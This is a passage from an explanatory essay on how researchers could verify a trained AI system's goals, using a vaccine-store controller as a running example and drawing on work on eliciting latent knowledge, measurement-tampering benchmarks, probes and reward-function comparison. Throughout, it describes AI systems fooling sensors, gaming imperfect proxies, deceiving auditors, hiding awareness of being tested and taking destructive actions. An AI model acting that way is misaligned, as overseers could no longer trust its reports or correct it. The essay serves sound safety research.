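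The proof is sound, but it shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. It depends mostly on the fourth assumption, since a method that responds only to scores can't separate two systems with equal scores. Real training doesn't respond only to scores. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first, and an honest reporter might be the simpler one. Christiano and colleagues point out that a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while a simulator needs a model of how people reason. But they add that the dictionary grows as the predictor becomes more complicated, while the model of people stays the same size. A language model trained on human writing probably has a good model of people already, which removes some of the translator's advantage.

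### Choosing by internal evidence

The theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour, so developers might still be able to choose between the two reporters by looking inside them. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, and Christiano and colleagues had already examined several such ideas. For example, a human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while a translator can often answer from earlier steps. Training could therefore penalise reporters that rely on late steps.

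One counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it knows what people will believe therefore finishes early and avoids the penalty.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, from a contest the center held. It would reward reporters whose answers change more when the predictor's state changes, since a simulator ignores everything that people can't see. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state only as a source of randomness, to pick one of the situations that fit the footage.

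These counterexamples show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work. The aim was to find a method that works in the worst case, so a single imaginable failure was enough to reject a proposal, whether or not it would fail on a real network.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) used only feedback on behaviour but told the model how good the feedback was. They trained a small Qwen model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. The rewards partly favoured agreeing with the user, and each prompt described how easily its evaluator could be swayed. They then tested the model with a prompt describing an evaluator that nobody could sway, a description that had never appeared in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

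This is a large improvement for such a simple change, but it appeared in only six of the nine training runs. The theorem allows this result, since it rules out a guarantee of success but not a good chance of it. The method could work for the vaccine store if developers described some inspectors as trusting the display and others as carrying their own thermometers. However, the network would still have to guess what an inspector who was never wrong would say.

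### Detecting tampered measurements

Detecting when measurements can't be trusted is a simpler task than getting honest answers to every question. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four sets of examples for this task. Measurement tampering means changing several measurements to make it falsely appear that a system has achieved an outcome. Each example has a fact in question and several measurements that are supposed to track it.

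| Examples | Fact in question | Measurements | Training examples | Share where every measurement is falsely positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a diamond in a vault | Three printed checks | 25,000 | 8% |
| Stories | Whether an AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find from three checks | 3,825 | 13% |
| Edited texts | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Whether the edited text has three properties | 5,313 | 2% |
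| Functions | Whether a program is correct | The results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 | About 5% |

In the diamond programs, a simulated robber might remove the diamond while other code replaces the command that prints the vault's contents with one that always prints "Diamond". In the stories, an AI might build a fake bank website to deceive the auditor.

In the trusted part of each set, the measurements always match the facts, as on ordinary days in the vaccine store. The rest is untrusted, and the researchers hid the facts there during training. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random true success above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

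One of their methods removes the appearance from the activations and examines what is left. Suppose the store's network has one number for the temperature and one for the thermometer reading, each 1 for cold and −1 for warm. An ordinary cold hour gives (1, 1), an ordinary warm hour gives (−1, −1), and a warm hour with the thermometer stuck on cold gives (−1, 1). A probe trained only on ordinary hours might add the two numbers. The ordinary hours would score 2 and −2, and the stuck hour would score 0, halfway between them.

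Now suppose the untrusted records contain four truly cold hours for every stuck one. The average activation is (0.6, 1) when the reading is low and (−1, −1) when it is high. The difference is (1.6, 2), which is mostly the direction of the reading. The method removes this direction, leaving only the component at right angles to it, along (2, −1.6). The cold hour now scores 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, the warm hour scores −0.4, and the stuck hour scores −2 − 1.6 = −3.6. A probe trained on the ordinary hours would put the stuck hour well on the warm side. The method worked because the network kept the temperature separate from the reading.

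Another method uses examples where the measurements disagree, which suggests that something has interfered with some of them. Researchers can train a probe on these examples to recognize how the network represents interference, then use it to check examples where all the measurements agree.

Roger and colleagues' results depended heavily on the dataset. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple ones, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the hidden facts. On the stories, the probe for signs of interference did best but was far from perfect, and some simple methods ranked false successes above true ones. On the functions, the simple methods did better than the more elaborate ones.

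Roger and colleagues call the diamond set their least realistic and warn that a method could succeed on it by exploiting patterns absent from more realistic data. The networks were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues still list benchmarks like these among what researchers need to test proposed solutions.

### True, and believed to be true

The temperature and the inspector's belief raise the further question of whether a network distinguishes what is true from what people believe. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied this by having language models play 15 characters from the past. Ten were historical people, such as Charles Darwin, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that people of the time believed,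 such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements that people of the time would have rejected.

They trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, and a second probe to tell falsehoods people once believed from falsehoods they rejected. The second probe was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's (cosine similarity −0.003). The truth probe gave average scores of −1.10 to the believed falsehoods, −0.97 to the rejected ones, and +0.41 to statements that were true and believed at the time. So Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had information about what people once believed that was separate from its information about what is true.

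This is encouraging because it means a network can represent a fact and a belief about it separately. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, directions for unrelated properties are usually nearly at right angles to each other, so the angle shows only that the two probes detect different things. The believed and rejected falsehoods may also differ in other ways. For example, the instructions for writing the rejected ones asked for invented historical events, which a probe could recognise without any information about belief.

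A more serious problem is that the truth probe learned from true statements that people today also believe. The experiment separates truth from what Victorians believed, but not from what we believe. A direction for "educated people now accept this" would have passed the same test just as easily. To separate truth from current belief, researchers would need true statements that almost everyone today rejects, and they can't label those without another way to find out the truth, such as the second thermometer in the vaccine store.

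The study also shows that a truth direction can change. After training on 300 in-character answers, Llama played its characters convincingly, but the training moved the falsehoods they believed only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. When someone questioned one of these claims, the model stood by it only 14.2% of the time.

The researchers compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful in general. Such training moved false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities 28% of the way, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. It also turned the truth direction by about 55°, so researchers should refit a probe after further training. Probes also depend on the prompts used to build them.

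### Varying the state and the reading separately

Finding separate directions doesn't show which one controls the compressor. To find out, researchers can carry out a test in three steps.

The engineer fills in the missing combinations by warming the store while holding the thermometer at 5 °C, and cooling it while holding the thermometer at 12 °C. She runs each test both with an inspector who knows about it and with one who doesn't. A second thermometer that isn't connected to the network records the true temperature. The network must also receive some evidence of the truth, such as a reading that hasn't changed for six hours while the door stood open. Without such evidence, even a network that aims at a cold store would make the same mistake as the referee with the unlucky linesmen, and its behaviour wouldn't reveal its goal.

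Researchers look for a separate direction for each of the three variables. They train the probes on all eight combinations in equal numbers, because the temperature and the reading match so often in ordinary records that a probe trained to detect one also detects the other.

Researchers do an interchange intervention on the temperature alone, with an ordinary cold hour as the base and a warm hour as the source, and check whether the compressor runs. They then do the same for the reading alone and for the inspector's belief alone.

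| When the network waits | Only the temperature changed to warm | Only the reading changed to warm | Only the belief changed to warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the store is cold | Run | Wait | Wait |
| When the reading is cold | Wait | Run | Wait |
| When the inspector believes it is cold | Wait | Wait | Run |
| Only when all three are cold | Run | Run | Run |
| When any two are cold | Wait | Wait | Wait |
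| When any one is cold | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The last two rules give the same results here, so researchers should also start from an ordinary warm hour and change one part to cold. A network that needs two of the three parts to be cold before it waits will still run the compressor, and one that needs only one cold part will wait.

The test must allow for networks that may use the temperature to predict the reading. Suppose a network plans ahead and chooses the action with the lowest predicted reading. If researchers change its temperature state to warm, its predicted reading will rise and the compressor will run, as if the network chose by the temperature. They should hold the predicted reading fixed while changing the temperature state. They could also give the network a way to blow cold air on the thermometer alone. A network that chooses by the reading should rate this option highly,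 and strong optimisation tends to find such options.

The swaps can mislead in the same ways as any interchange test, so researchers should check them against the stuck hours. If the choice follows the temperature, the network should run the compressor in a warm hour with a stuck thermometer without anyone changing its activations, provided it has registered that the store is warm.

### When the network has no concept of the state

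The test assumes that the controller has a temperature state to change. The original controller, with one thermometer, a door sensor and a weather forecast, may not have one. If every warm hour in its training had a high reading, it could do its job perfectly by passing the reading to the compressor. Its activation for a stuck hour would then be the same as for an ordinary cold hour. Removing the direction of the reading, as in the method above, would leave nothing for a probe to find.

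A failed search doesn't prove that the concept is missing, because a network may hold the same information in a different form. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that has no state for "the diamond is in the vault" but has a separate state for what is at each point in space. A translator could work out the answer by checking each point inside the vault. Similarly, a controller might hold a temperature for each of 20 shelves and nothing for the store as a whole. The store is cold enough when the warmest shelf is at or below 8 °C, so researchers would have to change all 20 states together. Christiano and colleagues worry most about networks whose states have no such simple relation to human concepts. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover these networks, because Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system share the same variables. They ask what an honest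 answer could be if the question doesn't match anything in the system's model of the world.

If the network really has a concept only of the thermometer reading and not of the temperature, asking it about the temperature can't produce an honest answer, and penalising dishonest reporters won't help. It also can't have a cold store as such for its goal, however well it has kept the vaccines so far. In Sellars's terms, the network doesn't even treat the reading as an appearance. The owner can conclude that nothing in the network would register the vaccines getting warm if the thermometer got stuck.

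Developers could try to give the network the missing concept. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that a good predictor of a camera's footage must model both the camera and the world beyond it, because anything in the world might affect the camera later. They add that a predictor will probably model distant things less accurately, because they affect its predictions less. Training a controller to predict the readings of several thermometers, including some that fail, would therefore encourage it to represent the temperature they share.

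Astronomers similarly worked out where Neptune was from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But even a network that had learned to infer the real temperature might not use that estimate to control the compressor, so researchers would have to repeat the swaps after the new training.

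## Which kind of sameness checking a goal requires

A network may estimate the real temperature of the vaccine store but still control the compressor using the thermometer reading. Goal verification means establishing what a trained system is trying to bring about, well enough to rely on the answer. We can start from what a goal is to see which kind of match between concepts this requires.

### From choices to concepts

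The argument has four steps:

1. A system's goal shows in what it picks out from the situations it can bring about.
2. To check the goal, we have to predict those choices, including ones the system has not yet made.
3. We make the prediction with a human concept, as in "it will pick a plan that keeps the store cold enough". The prediction is reliable only if the concept the system uses to sort its plans agrees with ours across the situations it can bring about.
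4. A system can have a concept that agrees with ours and not use it to choose. So the concept that agrees must also be the one that drives the choice.

The first step is close to a principle Chalmers describes, that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) adds that goals combine with new knowledge, while habits don't. Psychologists test for this by moving the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops going to the old place has a goal, and a rat that keeps going there may only have a habit. So the evidence for a goal includes what a system does when its options or information change. We also need to know a system's beliefs as well as its goal, because the beliefs may be false, as with the model that took 8 °C to be 50 °F.

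The first step covers even a goal that never shows. Suppose a controller would sacrifice the vaccines to save electricity, but only if nobody looked at the records for a month. An unwatched month is one of the circumstances it could meet, so the first step applies. The second step is harder, because the controller may never have faced that choice in a test.

In the third step, we decide how much agreement we need. The two concepts should agree in every situation the system could produce in the circumstances it might meet. If the store has a fan that the controller can point at the thermometer, those situations include a warm store with a low reading. Agreement on past records alone is too little, and no engineer could achieve agreement on every conceivable case. If the system could never make one concept apply without the other, as with TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL for closed figures, the check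 can treat them as one.

### Ten plans in ten thousand

Suppose each evening the controller compares 10,000 plans for the next day that differ in when they run the compressor, fan and defroster. Every plan would keep the reading at or below 8 °C. Under 9,990 of them, the store would stay cold too. Under the other 10, the fan would blow cold air over the thermometer while the rest of the store warmed up. LOW READING applies to all 10,000 plans and COLD ENOUGH to 9,990, so the two concepts agree on 99.9% of them.

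Suppose the controller picks the cheapest plan with a low reading. Cooling a thermometer takes less electricity than cooling a room, so the 10 plans are probably the cheapest, in which case the controller picks one of them every time. Even if they were no more likely than other plans to be the cheapest, it would pick one about once in 1,000 evenings, and the chance of at least one warm day in a year would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. Average agreement counts every plan equally, but the vaccines depend only on the plan the controller picks.

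Higher agreement wouldn't solve the problem. If only one plan kept the thermometer in range while the store got too warm, the concepts would agree on 99.99% of plans, and the controller would still pick that plan whenever it was the cheapest. High agreement isn't necessary either. Suppose another controller sorts plans by whether the store's actual temperature stays at or below 7 °C, and 2,000 plans would leave it between 7 and 8 °C. This controller agrees with the engineer on only 80% of plans, but it never spoils the vaccines.

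The danger also grows with the amount of searching. Suppose the 10 plans are the cheapest, but the controller has time to compare only a random part of the list:

| Plans compared | Chance of picking one that fools the thermometer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

A controller could therefore work well for years and then fail when engineers gave it a faster chip, even though its concept and goal stayed the same. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports this pattern in a wide range of simulated environments, where pursuing an imperfect stand-in for the true aim often improves the true outcome up to a critical point and then makes it worse. The paper derives a rule for stopping before that point. For the vaccine store, this would mean limiting how many plans the controller may compare.

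The example suggests that checking the plans the controller ranks highest is a better test than random sampling. Researchers who check 100 random plans have about a 10% chance of including one that fools the thermometer, but checking the controller's top 10 will find all 10 that do. They should repeat the test with different prices, because a plan that ranks 5,000th today may rank first when electricity becomes more expensive. They also need an independent way to tell how warm the store would get.

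### When two goals are the same

Reinforcement learning trains systems by rewarding them. It expresses a goal as a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value J is the expected total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount γ for every step of delay. Two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still express the same goal.

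Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence's form, and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that preferences determine a utility function only up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that two such functions rank all policies the same way only if a change of this kind turns one into the other.

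Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious case. Klassen (2016), in slides about the paper under the same title, explains it with a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching its destination. To speed up learning, we might add 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than arriving. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

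The remedy is to give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add only the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the destination, and γ is 1. A step forward now earns 3 extra points and a step back loses an extra 3, so going forward and back still loses 2 points in total. The points added along any route from a given start to the destination sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, which is the same for every route. The best policies are therefore the same as before, although the rewards are different.

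Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use a complete list of the changes that leave the ranking of all policies as it was. There are three:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding a change in potential
- moving reward between the possible results of one action without changing the average

The last of these depends on how the world works. Suppose defrosting leaves the store cold half the time and warm half the time. Rewards of 10 for cold and 0 for warm then average 5, the same as a reward of 5 for either result. If defrosting instead leaves the store cold 90% of the time, the averages are 9 and 5, so the two reward functions may lead to different choices. Whether two reward functions are the same goal therefore depends on what the system can bring about. Rewards for COLD ENOUGH and LOW READING are one goal in a store where no policy could produce a warm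 room with a low reading, but they are two goals once the controller has the fan.

Skalse and colleagues also ask how to measure the difference between two goals. Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work, because a reward function and 1,000 times itself are far apart but rank policies identically, and a tiny reward function is close to its negative but ranks policies in the opposite order. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance that removes the effect of potentials and then uses a correlation, which ignores scale. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) added information about how the environment responds to actions.

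The distance in *STARC* removes the effect of all three changes, so it is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. Let R₁ be the human's reward function and R₂ the system's, and let π₂ be any policy that R₂ rates at least as high as π₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant and d is the distance. The left side is what the human loses if the system changes from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the difference between the best and the worst policy by the human's standard. This is a limit on the worst case, which is what average agreement failed to provide. In the example with 10,000 plans, give the human a reward of 1 for a cold store and 0 for a warm one. A plan that fools the thermometer loses the whole range, so the distance must be at least 1/U, however rare such plans are. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower limit too, so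 a large distance means that some change of policy would be costly.

Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for the new measure and 0.78 for each of the two earlier ones. Estimating a distance from samples was less successful. In a simulation of a system reaching a target, the estimate was 0.90 for a reward function that expressed the same goal and 1.71 for one that expressed the opposite goal. Such an estimate can rank candidates but can't confirm that two goals are the same. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that almost all pairs are close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (same ranking) to 1 (opposite ranking), so a distance of 0.45 is hardly better than having unrelated goals.

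These results have two limits for goal verification. One is that some goals can't be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state, as Abel and colleagues proved in 2021. Suppose a store owner accepts using either of two compressors, A or B, all day, but not switching between morning and evening. The evening reward for A would have to be higher than for B to make A all day better than switching from A to B, and lower to make B all day better than switching from B to A. A researcher who assumed that such a reward function could express every goal would describe this one wrongly.

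The more serious limit is that someone has to write both reward functions over the same list of states, and a trained network usually stores no such list. If researchers call one of its states "cold store" when the state stands for the temperature reading, the measured distance between two different goals may be 0. Researchers therefore have to match the concepts before they can use the mathematics to determine which differences between goals matter.

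### What each criterion contributes

Checking a machine's goal requires showing that its concept agrees with the human one across the situations the machine can bring about, and that the machine bases its choices on that concept. None of the criteria for matching concepts establishes both.

| Criterion | What it contributes | What it fails to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | A direct measure of agreement, which covers new situations if researchers create them | That the system uses the concept, or that agreement holds for the plans it would pick |
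| Inferential role | Predictions about cases that have not happened, such as a stuck thermometer | That the state behind the system's answers also chooses its plans |
| Structure | Candidates for a match when researchers don't know what any state stands for | That close neighbours such as COLD ENOUGH and LOW READING are the right way round |
| Causal role | Evidence about which state changes the choice | That the state deserves its label, since researchers supply the algorithm and the names |

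Checking a goal requires testing both extension and causal role. Researchers have to test extension on plans that rival concepts classify differently, prioritizing the plans the system ranks highest. They have to test causal role on the same plans, to confirm that the state driving the choice is the one whose extension they measured. Otherwise they could find one state that agrees with COLD ENOUGH and another that drives the compressor, and mistake them for the same state.

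Inferential role and structure are more useful for finding rival concepts to test. If a language model wrongly answers a question about a stuck thermometer, the error shows researchers where to look. But the system need not share all of the engineer's inferences. If it has a false belief about where vaccines come from but still picks the plans she would pick, that belief doesn't put the stock at risk.

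### Concepts and attitudes

Chalmers would ask for more than this. He defends propositional interpretability, which explains a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the store is cold or wanting it to be. He proposes a long-term project, thought logging, to build a tool that would list a system's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

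Attitudes matter here. Changing a controller's temperature state might start the compressor only because the controller uses the temperature to predict the reading, so researchers have to hold the predicted reading fixed during the swap. The fourth step of the argument therefore has to be interpreted narrowly, to mean that the matching concept must be the one the system uses to rank the outcomes it predicts.

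Existing tools are weak at checking goals. Chalmers notes that probes suit states like beliefs and that there is no obvious way to extend them to goals. He also discusses a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters someone. A model can flatter people without having the concept SYCOPHANCY, just as a person can be rude without thinking about rudeness. Such a pattern might affect a system's choices without being a concept of anything the system is trying to bring about.

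A log could also show which goals are means to others. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an AI that confuses what a person wants for its own sake with what they want only as a means. The engineer wants a cold store because she wants usable vaccines. Her concept COLD ENOUGH also applies to a store at −10 °C, but that temperature would ruin any vaccine that must not freeze. A controller could share her concept exactly, use it to choose what to do, and still ruin the vaccines because she stated her goal too simply.

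But the owner of the vaccines doesn't need a full log. Chalmers notes that a system may have infinitely many attitudes, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and he suggests recording only the most significant ones. For her, those are the attitudes that could change which plan the controller picks for her store.

### Whether rough labels are enough

Some researchers would accept much less precision. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that we should judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. If the purpose is to catch a dangerous system, a label such as "interferes with sensors" might be enough, even if it matches no human concept exactly.

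Suppose a monitor using this label flags 9 of the 10 plans that fool the thermometer, along with 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. People can easily review 109 plans. If the engineers then delete the bad plans and let the controller choose from the rest, it will pick the one bad plan the monitor missed, because that plan now scores best. If they instead stop the controller and examine it after the first confirmed case, one correct flag is enough. A rough label can help people find out that a goal is wrong, but it is poor evidence that a goal is right, because the controller's search will find whatever the label misses.

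Recent tools fit this pattern. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from those words. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the words have to carry information about the activation. In a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported the finding. AI agents that used the tool also did better than the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

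Those are real successes at detection, but certifying a goal is harder because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful. If a store's actual temperature and the temperature reading agree in nearly all of the tool's training text, "the store is cold" and "the reading is low" would rebuild the activation about equally well.

### Whether behaviour alone must do

The argument from choice seems to support the view that behaviour should settle what a system's goals are. If a goal shows in choices, then someone who could see every choice a system would ever make would know its goal without looking inside. The philosopher Donald Davidson considered only behaviour when he asked how to work out another person's beliefs and desires, but Chalmers reports that such approaches have gradually fallen out of favour.

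Behaviour is part of the evidence. Williams and colleagues recommend studying unexpected behaviour in unusual cases, because different algorithms fail in different ways. Checking the controller's 10 highest-ranked plans is a behavioural test that could reveal the problem in an afternoon.

Nobody can observe every choice a system makes. Engineers can't test how it behaves when nobody is watching, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust when a model is deceptive, and that it isn't clear whether current methods for looking inside networks are good enough to deal with such failures either.

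Past behaviour is also a poor guide to new combinations of goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging its two routes gives a path straight to the big cheese that misses both small ones. To predict what the rat will do when it wants all three, we have to combine its goals and then work out the best route.

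Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its internal steps. Verifying a goal doesn't require the second kind for its own sake, because two controllers that would always pick the same plans have the same goal for the owner's purposes, even if they work differently inside. But the internal steps are evidence about choices that nobody has observed. If researchers find that a controller ranks plans by the predicted reading, they can predict what it will do with a fan before anyone installs one.

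### What laboratories concluded in 2026

Anthropic used this kind of evidence in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. It monitored the model's activations on a large scale during training and analysed the internal representations behind destructive actions. It said that features it had labelled "transgressive action" had a "dual role". If a feature has two roles, researchers can't tell from its label which one it is playing in a particular case.

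Anthropic's overall judgement became slightly less favourable during the year. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "very low". In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", following a report from August.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. The argument rests on the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment that appears only in some contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. This evidence suggests that certain bad goals are probably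 absent, which may be enough for deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't verify the models' goals, because it doesn't identify what they are trying to bring about.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models' written reasoning may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

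The team also investigates incidents, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. This is closer to the fourth step of the argument, since the investigators are looking for the state that drove a choice. It is easier than verifying a goal because they know which choice to explain and can focus on the rivals that matter for it.

### Whether the standard is too strict

By this standard, it may seem that no two people could have the same goal. For example, two engineers may disagree about whether ten minutes at 9 °C is cold enough, and some plans would produce exactly those conditions.

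The standard requires only that the engineer would accept the plans the system picks, not that the two agree on every plan. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 plans are borderline in this way. A controller that picks only plans every engineer accepts is safe, however it would classify the 500. If it picks borderline plans, the owner can decide which engineer's concept it should follow. This standard is weaker than matching a person's concept, but stronger than agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other, since a controller could reach that rate of agreement and still pick one of the 10 bad plans.

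We can rely on colleagues without checking their concepts this way because a colleague compares only a handful of plans, makes mistakes we have learned to expect, and works among people who would notice a fan pointing at the thermometer. A person with a strong motive and a lot of time to search for loopholes is more like the controller, and businesses that employ such people audit them.

The objection is stronger for a goal such as treating patients fairly. People disagree about fairness in many of the situations a system could bring about, perhaps including most of those it would rank highest. The plans that everyone accepts as fair may be too few for the system to do its job. For such goals, we can verify only something narrower, such as whether the system follows a particular rule or accepts a particular committee's decisions.

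### Whether it is too weak for a system that goes on learning

The opposite objection is that a check covers only the options a system has when researchers test it. How well a match survives new options depends on how much of the goal it covers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which is about inferring the goals of an agent that is still learning, sets out measures of success that range from weak ones, which require only the same best action, to strong ones, which require the same full set of values. Suppose a cooling failure leaves three possible results, and the engineer and three controllers value them as follows:

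| | Store repaired | Stock moved elsewhere | Stock left in a warm store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Controller 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Controller 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Controller 3 | 25 | 17 | 5 |

All four prefer a repair, so we couldn't tell them apart with a test in which repair is possible. If no repair is possible, Controller 1 leaves the stock to spoil. Controller 2 ranks the results as the engineer does, but it can choose differently when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose an attempted repair works half the time and otherwise leaves the stock in a warm store. The engineer values the attempt at 5 and moving the stock at 6, so she moves it. Controller 2 values them at 5 and 1, so it attempts the repair. Controller 3 has the engineer's values multiplied by 2 with 5 added. It values the attempt at 15 and moving the stock at 17, so it moves the stock too, and it will agree with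 her about any gamble over these three results.

Testing a system's second and third choices, and its choices under uncertainty, is therefore useful even when its first choice is always right. But Controller 3 matches the engineer only on results that both already distinguish. Further learning can add results that neither had considered, and can change the concepts themselves. For example, the robots that collected triangular frames by counting angles had the same goal as those that counted sides until the factory began making open frames.

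No test of present choices can rule this out, so engineers should list the options that a successful check covered. They would need to repeat the check after further training and whenever the system gains a new way to act, such as a fan or an internet connection. For a controller with 10,000 plans, checking the plans it ranks highest is quick enough to repeat often. Repeating the check is much harder for a system that finds new options faster than people can examine them.
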